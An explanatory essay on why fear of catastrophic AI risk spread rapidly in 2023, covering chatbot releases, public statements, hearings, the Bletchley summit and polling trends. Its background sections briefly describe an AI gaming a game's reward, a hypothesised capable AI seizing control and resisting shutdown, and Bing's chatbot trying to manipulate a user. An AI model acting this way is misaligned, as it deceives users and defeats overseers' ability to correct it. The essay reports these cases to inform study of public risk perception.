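# Why catastrophic AI risk gained mainstream attention so quickly in 2023

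## What happened in 2023 and what there is to explain

In the first half of 2023, the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe spread from a small specialist community to front-page news, opinion polls and government policy. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. Existential risk is the part of it that would cause human extinction or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's future. Whether these dangers are real is a separate question from why so many people began to discuss them within about six months, because how quickly a warning spreads does not depend only on whether it is correct.

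### The argument and the technology

The argument was decades old by 2023. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) traces it to 1965, when the computer scientist I. J. Good reasoned that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and so leave human intelligence far behind. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the same theme, *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, with the researchers Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, publicly warned that people might be unable to control AI.

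The AI safety community here means the researchers, nonprofits and funders who worked on catastrophic AI risk before 2023. Their core claim was that AI may outperform people at nearly everything before anyone solves the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI reliably do what people want. A very capable system with a badly chosen goal would then have reason to gain control and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. Developers had seen a small example of the problem when they rewarded a program for points in a racing game. It learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

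The AI systems that most people encountered in 2023 were large language models, which learn from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) quotes OpenAI's example of an unfinished sentence, "instead of turning left, she turned ___". Human reviewers then judge the model's answers, and the developer trains it further towards the answers the reviewers prefer. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier AI.

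### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The launch post (OpenAI, 2022) described it as a free research preview and warned that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The post did not list catastrophe among the limitations. The underlying model belonged to a series that had finished training in early 2022, so for the public, much of the novelty was the free conversation rather than the model itself.

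On 7 February 2023 Microsoft (2023) added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using an OpenAI model it described as more powerful than ChatGPT. A week later Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, spent two hours talking with it. Its replies included a declaration of love and an attempt to convince him to leave his wife. Roose came away "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened", as Mollman reported, though he admitted that he had been trying to push the system beyond its usual responses.

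GPT-4 followed on 14 March. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, described the release as part of an increasingly heated competition among technology companies. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10 percent.

The next event was the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It is dated 22 March, but the press treated it as published on 29 March. Fortune (2023) reported that day that the letter had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. Tegmark and Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn had helped found the institute. The signatories called on AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful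 than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

The letter based its case on four questions: should machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and should people automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk "loss of control of our civilization"? It combined concerns about misinformation and unemployment with the older fear of losing control, and it never used the word "extinction". The footnotes are just as mixed, listing Bostrom's book alongside *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others that deals largely with existing harms.

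The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, explained that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market. No pause followed, but for some signatories a pause was not the main point. In interviews for *Why They're Worried* (2023), the researcher Joe Kwon welcomed the prospect of public attention to the risks "even if the moratorium failed", and James Koppel, who worried most about existential risk, said he would do a lot to convince even one person to take it more seriously. The two disagreed widely about which problems were pressing.

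Also on 29 March, *Time*, a magazine for general readers, published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky that was explicitly about human extinction. Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of superhuman AI for about two decades. He thought a six-month pause was far too short and wanted large training runs to stop altogether, because he believed superhuman AI built with anything like current knowledge would probably kill everyone.

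In early May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he was leaving Google, partly so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for work on neural networks, the technique behind large language models. Two days after the *New York Times* published an interview with him, he told a conference that AI was an "existential threat", Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. By then, sounding alarms about AI was "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era", according to the Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023), which listed Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger among those doing it.

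Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. He suggested that the government might license and test AI models above some threshold of capability. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he told the senators. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), also shows how unsettled the subject still was. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which the senator called his own biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, remarked that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not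 yet said what was.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories declared that the whole world should treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to entire societies. According to its preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might overcome that. The organisers also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried, so that each expert would know that others shared the worry and that everyone else knew it too.

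Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories that day. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, and the chief executives of three leading AI developers: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no leaders from Meta had signed. The pause letter that spring made a specific demand without mentioning extinction. The extinction statement made no specific demand, which may help to explain why the heads of those companies could sign it.

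On 1 and 2 November the British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and does not use the word "extinction".

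### Three outcomes under one name

On the day of the extinction statement, the sceptics Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, which called 2023 "the year extinction risk from AI went mainstream". As evidence, they pointed to leading publications, the British prime minister's office and a White House strategy document. These examples concern the press and governments, and leave open whether ordinary people had become more worried. The phrase "mainstream attention" can refer to either.

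Salience, concern and state adoption are separate outcomes. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds or in the news, whatever they think of it, and is usually measured by counting articles or internet searches. Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are. State adoption means a government makes the issue a stated priority and backs it with money, staff or diplomacy.

Public opinion, media coverage and state adoption can change independently. Someone who never thinks about AI may still tell a pollster that it is dangerous, because being asked prompts them to consider it. An issue can fill the newspapers for a month while the share of people who are worried hardly changes. Governments sometimes take up issues that few voters raise, and later drop them for reasons unrelated to public opinion or news coverage. Brookings, for example, describes policymakers moving away from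 existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. State adoption here means putting money, staff or diplomacy behind an issue, so it includes the Bletchley summit but not the Senate hearing.

Attention to AI could have soared in 2023 without any attention to catastrophic risk. "A year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing," Senator Josh Hawley said on 16 May, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". He was speaking of generative AI in general. A count of every article about AI cannot show whether attention to catastrophe rose too.

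### What an explanation has to explain

A precondition is a cause that was already in place, a trigger sets the change off, and an amplifier makes it larger. A precondition cannot explain timing by itself. Bostrom's book had been on sale for more than eight years when OpenAI released GPT-4, so it might explain what people said in 2023 but not why they said it then. A trigger has to come shortly before the rise in attention, and it should leave a mark in dated records of searches or news. Amplifiers are harder to establish, because that requires estimating how large the surge would have been without them.

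One event can also fill two of these roles. The pause letter was partly a response to GPT-4, and then became news itself. Someone who begins the account in November 2022 will probably call the letter an amplifier, while someone who begins in late March 2023 may call it the trigger. The extinction statement drew on earlier attention even more openly, because the Center for AI Safety cited a recent poll about Americans' fear of AI to show that public sentiment was increasingly on the signatories' side.

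Much disagreement about 2023 comes from people answering different questions. One is why catastrophic AI risk attracted wide attention at all, and the answer may lie in things that had been true for years. Another is why it did so in 2023 and not in 2016 or 2030, which calls for something that changed around then. A third is why the attention focused on extinction, which may need a separate explanation from the timing. Blumenthal opened the Senate hearing with harms he said people had already "seen" (disinformation, housing discrimination, the harassment of women, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes) and then turned to the loss of jobs. A public newly impressed by chatbots could have focused on any of these, or on bias in automated decisions, which researchers had documented for years.

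### The candidate explanations

There are five common explanations. The simplest is that people used the chatbots themselves, and conversing with a machine made an abstract argument believable. Another is that eminent scientists, above all Hinton, gave warnings that journalists and officials found harder to dismiss as science fiction. A third is that the AI safety community had spent a decade building up arguments, institutions and contacts, much of it with money and people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or work.

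A more suspicious account is that AI company leaders talked about extinction because it made their products seem powerful and invited rules that would suit them. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Lazar and colleagues raised a similar concern when they objected that industry leaders were proposing measures that "would further cement their power".

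The fifth explanation is news coverage. Journalists choose a frame, or angle, for a story, such as danger, progress or competition, and danger attracts readers. Repeated coverage may then start an availability cascade, a self-reinforcing process in which a claim seems more plausible because people hear it more often. The British government's decision to take up the issue also contributed, but mainly to state adoption, since the spring headlines came months before the summit.

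## How much attention rose, and how fast

Hardly anyone tracked public fear of an AI catastrophe before 2023, so no continuous record of it exists. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that comparable opinion data over long periods are rare for AI in general, and that most surveys capture a single moment. The available evidence is a few questions that pollsters repeated in the same words, many polls that nobody repeated, and search records, which are continuous but hard to interpret.

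### Searches and tweets

Google reports search interest as a relative index, not a count of searches. The busiest moment in the chosen place and period scores 100, and a score of 50 means half as much interest (Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues, 2022, *Super-forecasting the 'technological singularity' risks from artificial intelligence*). A chart for an obscure phrase therefore reaches 100 just as a chart for "AI" does, even if a thousand times fewer people typed it. This makes the index good for dating a rise in interest but poor for judging how many people were searching.

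Attention to AI in general began climbing quickly in about December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) compares a random sample of tweets about AI with Google searches in the United States and worldwide, and both had stayed roughly level until then. Not all of the new tweets were about what chatbots could do, let alone whether they were dangerous. The words that most distinguished the later tweets from the earlier ones included "memecoins" and "binance", which come from cryptocurrency trading.

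Google data from January 2022 onwards show that searches about existential risk from AI rose steeply only in the spring of 2023. Before then, *How popular is ChatGPT?*, by the research group AI Impacts, found that searches for AI alignment were increasing but ranked the subject as about as obscure as colonising the moon. The events from GPT-4 to the extinction statement took place within eleven weeks, too close together for search figures to separate their effects with any confidence.

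In the months after the peak, searches about existential risk fell back towards their earlier level, while searches for AI ethics, algorithmic bias and copyright stayed higher than they had been before the spring. Some of the fall may have come from people tiring of AI news in general that summer, without changing their minds about the warnings. Loukides (2023) reported in *The ChatGPT Surge* that "ChatGPT" became the sixth most common search in May 2023 on O'Reilly's learning platform, which many programmers use, then fell to eighth in June and nineteenth in July.

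Search figures also don't show why people searched. Someone who looks up AI extinction may be frightened, sceptical or writing a school essay. Sometimes the figures move for no apparent reason. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concerns a sharp jump in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" on 5 June 2025, which ended just as sharply at the start of August. One participant suggested a European Union consultation as the cause, but its dates fitted badly. Such abrupt changes look more like a measurement fault than a shift in public mood. The 2023 rise is more believable because it coincides with events that newspapers covered heavily.

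Pollsters can avoid some of these problems by asking people directly how much they have heard. In mid-December 2022, 26 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center (2023) that they had heard or read a lot about AI. By early August 2023, when Pew surveyed 11,201 people, that share had risen to 33 percent, and the share who had heard nothing had fallen from 15 percent to 10. A seven-point rise in under eight months is a real change, but much more gradual than the search charts suggest. Searches can multiply when a fairly small part of the public becomes very interested.

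### Worry before the spring of 2023

The most useful poll for the timing of concern is a telephone survey of 805 American adults that Monmouth University, in New Jersey, conducted from 26 to 30 January 2023. ChatGPT had been available for eight weeks, but Bing's chatbot, GPT-4 and both public statements were still to come.

The interviewers asked people how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Fifty-five percent were worried, 25 percent very and 30 percent somewhat. When Monmouth University asked 1,005 adults the same question in the spring of 2015, the total was 44 percent. Most of the change was at the two ends of the scale, with the "very worried" rising from 16 percent to 25 and the "not at all worried" falling from 27 percent to 16.

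A rise of 11 points between two polls of this size could be partly luck. The 2023 poll has a margin of error of 5.7 points and the 2015 poll one of 3.1. Uncertainty in a difference comes from both polls, and the usual way to combine the margins is to square them, add the squares and take the square root:

√(5.7² + 3.1²) ≈ 6.5

The rise is 11 points, plus or minus about 6.5. That margin is slightly too small, because Monmouth allowed for the effects of weighting and sample design in 2023 but treated the 2015 poll as a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection. If the design of the 2015 poll increased its error by the same proportion as in 2023, the margin on the rise is about 7.7 points, which is still smaller than the rise itself.

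The arithmetic covers only sampling error. Monmouth reached 70 percent of its respondents on landlines in 2015 but only 35 percent in 2023. Weighting by age, education, sex, race and region corrects for some of the effect of this change, but perhaps not all. Fear for human existence was one of the few things that changed between the two polls. Answers to Monmouth's other general questions barely moved, which is evidence that the second sample was not simply gloomier. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good was 42 percent in 2015 and 41 percent in 2023, and the share who thought it would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72 percent to 73 percent.

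Two polls taken nearly eight years apart cannot show when worry about AI rose. ChatGPT may have contributed, since 60 percent of the respondents in January 2023 had heard of products like it. But Monmouth found similar levels of concern among people who followed recent news about AI and people who did not, which suggests that the news did not produce the worry. The results by age suggest the same. Adults under 35 had the largest increase in awareness, with the share who had heard a lot about AI rising from 12 to 45 percent, but their worry about human existence rose by only about 4 points, compared with about 12 points among older adults. These subgroups contain a few hundred people at most, so the comparison by age is only suggestive.

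*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a survey of 1,232 Americans in November and December 2021, repeated with 1,169 new respondents in April and May 2023. The second group felt significantly more threatened by AI. At least some of the increase therefore came after late 2021, but both the release of ChatGPT and the pause letter came between the surveys.

### Britain: one cause among many

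The polling company YouGov has a longer series in Britain that asks a very different question. It gives people a list of possible causes of human extinction and lets them choose up to three as the most likely. In January 2022, for example, it put the list to 1,747 adults (YouGov, 2022). Five percent of Britons chose robots or artificial intelligence in 2016, and 7 percent did in February 2022. By June 2023 the share had risen to 17 percent (YouGov, 2023), and no other cause on the list had gained since February 2022.

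The figure rose 10 points in about fifteen months after hardly moving for six years, which is the clearest sign of a sudden shift in any of these polls. The shift was still among a minority, and in June 2023 the figures were 55 percent for nuclear war, 38 percent for climate change and 29 percent for a pandemic.

Answers to the question also shift with the news. Between January 2022 and the first weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the share choosing nuclear war rose from 43 percent to 61 percent, while YouGov found no real change in the other causes. Nuclear weapons had not become more destructive, though nuclear war may well have become more likely. Because people can name only three causes, the question measures something close to salience, meaning which dangers come to mind first.

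By 2023, AI had moved up the list of ways Britons thought the world might end, but they were no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime. That figure stayed between 9 and 11 percent. When YouGov separately asked what first came to mind when people thought about AI, 17 percent mentioned its apocalyptic potential and 52 percent mentioned its everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society.

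YouGov also asked which threats the government should prepare for, and concern about AI on this measure began rising well before ChatGPT. In 2016, 27 percent wanted contingency plans for threats from robots or AI. When YouGov repeated the question in January 2022, support had grown more for this threat than for any other on the list. It rose a further 20 points in the year or so before June 2023, to 64 percent. That implies a figure of about 44 percent in early 2022, so a little under half of the total increase came before most people had ever used a chatbot.

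### America after the pause letter

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". It first asked on 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter reached the newspapers, and 46 percent of the 20,810 adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned.

Critics on social media and in the press suspected that earlier questions in that poll, one of which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", had primed people to be afraid. So YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It asked about extinction in general first, listed AI beside eight other possible causes, let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and left questions about the pause until later. The total was again 46 percent.

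YouGov asked again on 20 November 2023, after Hinton's warnings, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. The later figures come from YouGov (2025), YouGov (2026) and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, which reports a YouGov survey from the end of 2024.

| Date of survey | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
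| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

In YouGov's surveys, concern was no higher in November 2023 than in April, despite seven months of heavy publicity. It fell from 46 percent to 43, a drop close to what chance alone could produce. Concern could have risen briefly in early June, after the extinction statement, and fallen back by November. The series has no reading from before April, so it cannot show how much the release of GPT-4 or the pause letter changed concern. Monmouth found 55 percent in January, but its questions and methods differed from YouGov's, so the gap between the two figures does not mean that worry fell by April.

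The decline to 36 percent by late 2024 is too large to be sampling error in polls of this size. Concern was still at 37 percent in March 2025 but then recovered. In spring 2026 it was within a percentage point of its level three years earlier, although AI systems had improved greatly in that time.

YouGov and Monmouth found opposite age patterns in worry about AI. In the YouGov poll of 7 to 11 April, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction from AI, against 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. In Monmouth's poll, 61 percent of those aged 55 and over were worried, against 46 percent of those under 35. Monmouth telephoned a random sample, while YouGov uses an online panel of volunteers, and older people who join such a panel may be unusually comfortable with technology. An explanation of 2023 that depends on either the young or the old being more worried is therefore supported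 by only one of the two polls.

### Why the percentages range from 4 to 61

Poll results in the spring of 2023 ranged from alarming to reassuring. The highest figure came from an Ipsos poll for Reuters, which surveyed 4,415 American adults online between 9 and 15 May. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) reported that 61 percent agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22 percent disagreed and 17 percent were unsure. The poll ended the day before Altman's Senate testimony, so the hearing cannot explain the result.

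A "risk to humanity" is a much broader idea than the end of the human race. Someone who fears mass unemployment or widespread disinformation can agree that AI poses such a risk. People may also agree without being worried, because they think the risk is very small. The 15-point gap between this poll and YouGov's in April is therefore little evidence of any change between the two months.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, ran a poll in April 2023 partly to test such differences. It analysed online answers from 2,444 American adults and adjusted them to match the population. The researchers suspected that "concerned" was ambiguous. People might use it to mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it, so the poll asked about worry and likelihood separately.

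In daily life, 72 percent of respondents worried a little or not at all about negative effects of any kind from AI, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. Nine percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 percent thought so for within 50 years. A YouGov poll that month set no time limit, and 44 percent of its respondents called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely. Many people accept that something could happen eventually but do not expect it within any period they can picture.

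Rethink Priorities then asked for the single most likely cause of extinction. Nuclear war got 42 percent and AI got 4 percent, the lowest of the five specific threats listed. This format can understate concern about AI, because someone who considers it the second most likely cause counts the same as someone who has never thought about it. The British version, with its three choices, captures more of that concern. When YouGov (2025) used that version in the United States in August 2025, 16 percent chose AI. Two months earlier, 43 percent of Americans had told YouGov they were concerned about extinction from AI. The 27-point difference came from changing the question.

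Even when a survey asks for an exact probability, the typical answer depends on which summary figure is reported. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes its earlier research on how likely Americans considered extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent, but the median was about 15 percent. Other researchers, such as the Existential Risk Observatory, ask people to name possible causes of extinction themselves instead of choosing from a list.

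Naming a specific danger can create some of the concern that a poll records. In YouGov's second April poll, 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 46 percent were concerned that AI would cause it and 66 percent that nuclear weapons would. This is illogical, because extinction by nuclear weapons is one form of extinction. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more probable than the broader category that contains it. A quarter of the sample was concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, which suggests that people may say they are "concerned" without being very worried. The same effect seems to occur with technology. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41 percent feared that some unspecified technology would end the human race, slightly fewer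 than the 45 percent who feared this of AI in spring 2026.

Small changes in wording sometimes matter little, however. In its second April poll, YouGov randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57 percent when the question gave no arguments, 61 percent when it mentioned the signatories' fears, and 60 percent when it also included the critics' reply. Rethink Priorities described the technology leaders as divided and found 51 percent in favour. The large differences arise when pollsters change the task, from agreeing with a statement to choosing from a list or estimating a probability, so only the repeated questions are useful for measuring change.

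### A jump in attention and a smaller rise in concern

The repeated poll questions leave little doubt that concern about AI and human survival had increased by 2023. The increase was modest compared with the surge in searches, and it started from a high base, as Monmouth's 2015 poll shows. In April 2019, Hot Air's *Poll* (2019) reported a ScottRasmussen.com survey in which 57 percent of voters called AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race. The survey's wording differs from Monmouth's, so the two results can't be used to measure a trend, but both suggest that many people had already considered the idea.

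Unlike concern, interest in existential risk rose and fell within months, so the events of spring 2023 and the winter before it probably best explain that year's headlines. The increase in concern may have older causes, since Monmouth recorded it before the spring began and later surges of publicity did not push the American figures much higher.

The gap between concern about AI and its priority as a political issue was still wide in 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. About 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent placed it among their two most important issues.

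## Public fear of AI before ChatGPT

Many Americans already worried that AI could threaten human survival when Monmouth first asked them in 2015, so chatbots cannot have created all of the concern that pollsters found in 2023. One explanation for how quickly AI risk gained attention that year is that novels and films had long since made the fear of intelligent machines familiar, and the events of the spring activated it. Psychologists call it priming when earlier exposure to an idea makes people quicker to recognise and accept it later.

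Public fear of AI is about as old as the computer. Oxford University Press (2018) describes newspaper reports from the years after the Second World War about the machines of Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer. One article warned that humans might become extinct as "victims of their own brain products". Others predicted mass job losses. When engineers displayed a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

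### What earlier polls found

In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do more good than harm. Thirty-nine percent expected more harm, 20 percent more good and 29 percent equal amounts of both. When Monmouth University repeated the question in 2015 and 2023, the share expecting more harm had barely changed, but the share expecting more good had fallen to 11 percent and then 9 percent. Because the question covers every kind of harm, including unemployment, the answers are evidence of long-standing unease about AI but not specifically of fear of catastrophe.

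Pollsters asked about catastrophe more directly in the 2010s. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which 50 percent of 2,200 Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. In the same poll, 51 percent supported AI research, which is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that AI might end humanity. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports that 36 percent of the British public told the British Science Association that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival.

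Many people had no settled view on whether AI was a threat. When Brookings surveyed 1,535 American internet users in May 2018, 32 percent called AI a threat to human beings, 24 percent called it no threat, and 44 percent did not know or gave no answer. Among those who chose, 57 percent saw a threat. In another Brookings survey a month later, 52 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that robots would be able to do most human activities within 30 years, but 61 percent were not worried about robots.

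The Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, conducted the most detailed survey of the period, polling 2,000 American adults in June 2018. *High-level machine intelligence* reports their views on machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical person. Thirty-four percent expected such machines to be harmful for humanity in the long run, including 12 percent who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. About a quarter expected them to be good. The median respondent thought there was a 54 percent chance that someone would build them within ten years, whereas AI researchers in an earlier survey had predicted a 50 percent chance by 2061.

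The respondents were not alarmed, even though they expected powerful machines so soon and often expected them to do harm. When they rated possible global risks from a list of 15, harm from AI within the next ten years came out as one of the less likely and less severe. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* suggests that Americans either did not regard AI as a serious global risk, or did but expected the damage to come later. Either way, concern about AI was fairly common but had low salience.

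The survey also included a small experiment in which some respondents received a message about AI's threat to humanity before answering questions about American investment in military AI and cooperation with China. The Center for the Governance of AI found that the message had no detectable effect on their policy preferences. Those questions are narrow, and a few lines in a questionnaire are much weaker than months of headlines, but the result is some evidence against the idea that any warning would have triggered a latent public fear.

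### What fiction could supply

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* traces stories about intelligent machines back to the golden servants in Homer's *Iliad*. The modern fear of such machines appears in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". Its robots rebel against their masters and destroy them. The *Terminator* films have told much the same story since 1984.

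Rebellion is only one of the standard plots in stories about AI. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) reviewed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted their themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, the hope for a life free of work comes with the fear of becoming redundant, and the hope of using AI to dominate others comes with the fear that the machines will turn on their owners. Each hope turns into its matching fear if people lose control.

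People can understand a warning with less explanation if they already know a similar story. The technical argument about losing control of AI has several steps, from a badly chosen goal to a system that has reason to resist shutdown. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* can picture the conclusion, that machines might overpower the people who built them, without knowing those steps. The extinction statement of May 2023 was 22 words long and did not explain how AI could kill anyone, but readers could imagine that for themselves.

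Fiction also gives journalists pictures and phrases. The Royal Society's workshops found that news organisations under time pressure choose from a small stock of familiar images, and that many British outlets illustrated articles about AI safety with the Terminator. Biased algorithms and fragile digital infrastructure are harder to turn into a gripping story. That may partly explain why extinction got so much attention in 2023 when there were many other harms to discuss.

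For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people in Britain about eight short claims about AI. The one on rebellion was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Forty-four percent had come across this idea in the media or in conversation, 45 percent felt concerned about it and 7 percent felt excited. Thirty percent thought it likely to come true and 16 percent unlikely. More people, 55 percent, recognised the claim that machines would replace people in jobs and relationships.

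There is little evidence that these people got the idea from fiction. Before they saw the claims, 622 of them explained AI in their own words. A quarter mentioned robots, and Cave and colleagues attribute this confusion between AI and robots partly to films. But only 14 people mentioned fiction itself. Six named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. Nobody had asked them where their ideas came from, so the low number does not rule fiction out.

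A general distrust of technology might explain the worry about AI as well as films do. Monmouth University's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that 54 percent of people with no more than a high school education were worried about AI's threat to human existence, compared with 28 percent of college graduates. Films alone probably don't explain this gap, since both groups have presumably seen the same ones.

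### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Polls are too rare to show whether the fear was constant between 1987 and 2015, but newspapers are a continuous record. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) analyzed over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, taken from more than three million *New York Times* articles published from 1986 to 2016. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was and marked any specific hopes or fears.

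The share of articles about AI that expressed fear of losing control of it more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. This fear rose similarly in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015. Coverage of AI in general also increased sharply from late 2009.

These increases started from a low level. The 30 years of newspaper articles contain only 231 mentions of losing control of AI, fewer than eight a year on average. That count is generous because it includes every paragraph that even one worker marked. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another fear, the military use of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period.

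The association between AI and the keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, well before worries about control became common. This fits badly with the idea that fiction drove the newspaper's growing fear. The later articles that Fast and Horvitz quote report on computer scientists debating limits on research, and on the concerns of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

### The wave of 2014 and 2015

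Musk and Hawking belonged to a smaller wave of alarm that resembled the one in 2023 in many ways. The release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI, prompted Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek to publish an article in the *Independent*, a British newspaper, on 1 May 2014. They argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", though tempting, could be the worst mistake in history.

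Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Musk wrote on Twitter that year that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". By December the media were "buzzing" with concern about existential risk, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). In May 2015, Krakovna's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* described the media as relentlessly focused on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates.

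Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, analysed tweets from 2007 to 2018 and found that the risks people linked to AI were mostly existential, and that these became popular after the last quarter of 2014. They traced the change to public statements by experts, since no disaster had occurred. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, accepts that the prestigious people who issued warnings between 2014 and 2018 were authorities in their own fields but questions their knowledge of AI.

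British newspapers had occasionally covered existential risk from AI before ChatGPT. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". The first British newspaper article dates from 2007, and the search found only about 200 by June 2023. When Cambridge academics set up a centre to study such risks in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for "Terminator studies". Musk's name appeared more often from 2015, alongside those of Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees.

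The phrase "existential risk" became more common in the press after the famous warnings, although this wave is often said to have faded. Nerlich found over 2,000 articles in English-language news worldwide, with a clear increase from around 2017, which may partly reflect the growth of AI coverage in general. But AI did not gain a lasting place among the public's main fears. In YouGov's British polls, the share choosing AI as a likely cause of human extinction stayed very small from 2016 to early 2022.

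Nobody seems to have measured why the warnings had so little effect, so the reasons can only be inferred. The warnings themselves did not change much, and Musk was still calling AI a fundamental risk to civilisation in 2017. The *Guardian* noted that year that people thought of AI's destructive potential as distant. The AI achievements in the news, such as a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, were impressive but gave most readers nothing to try for themselves.

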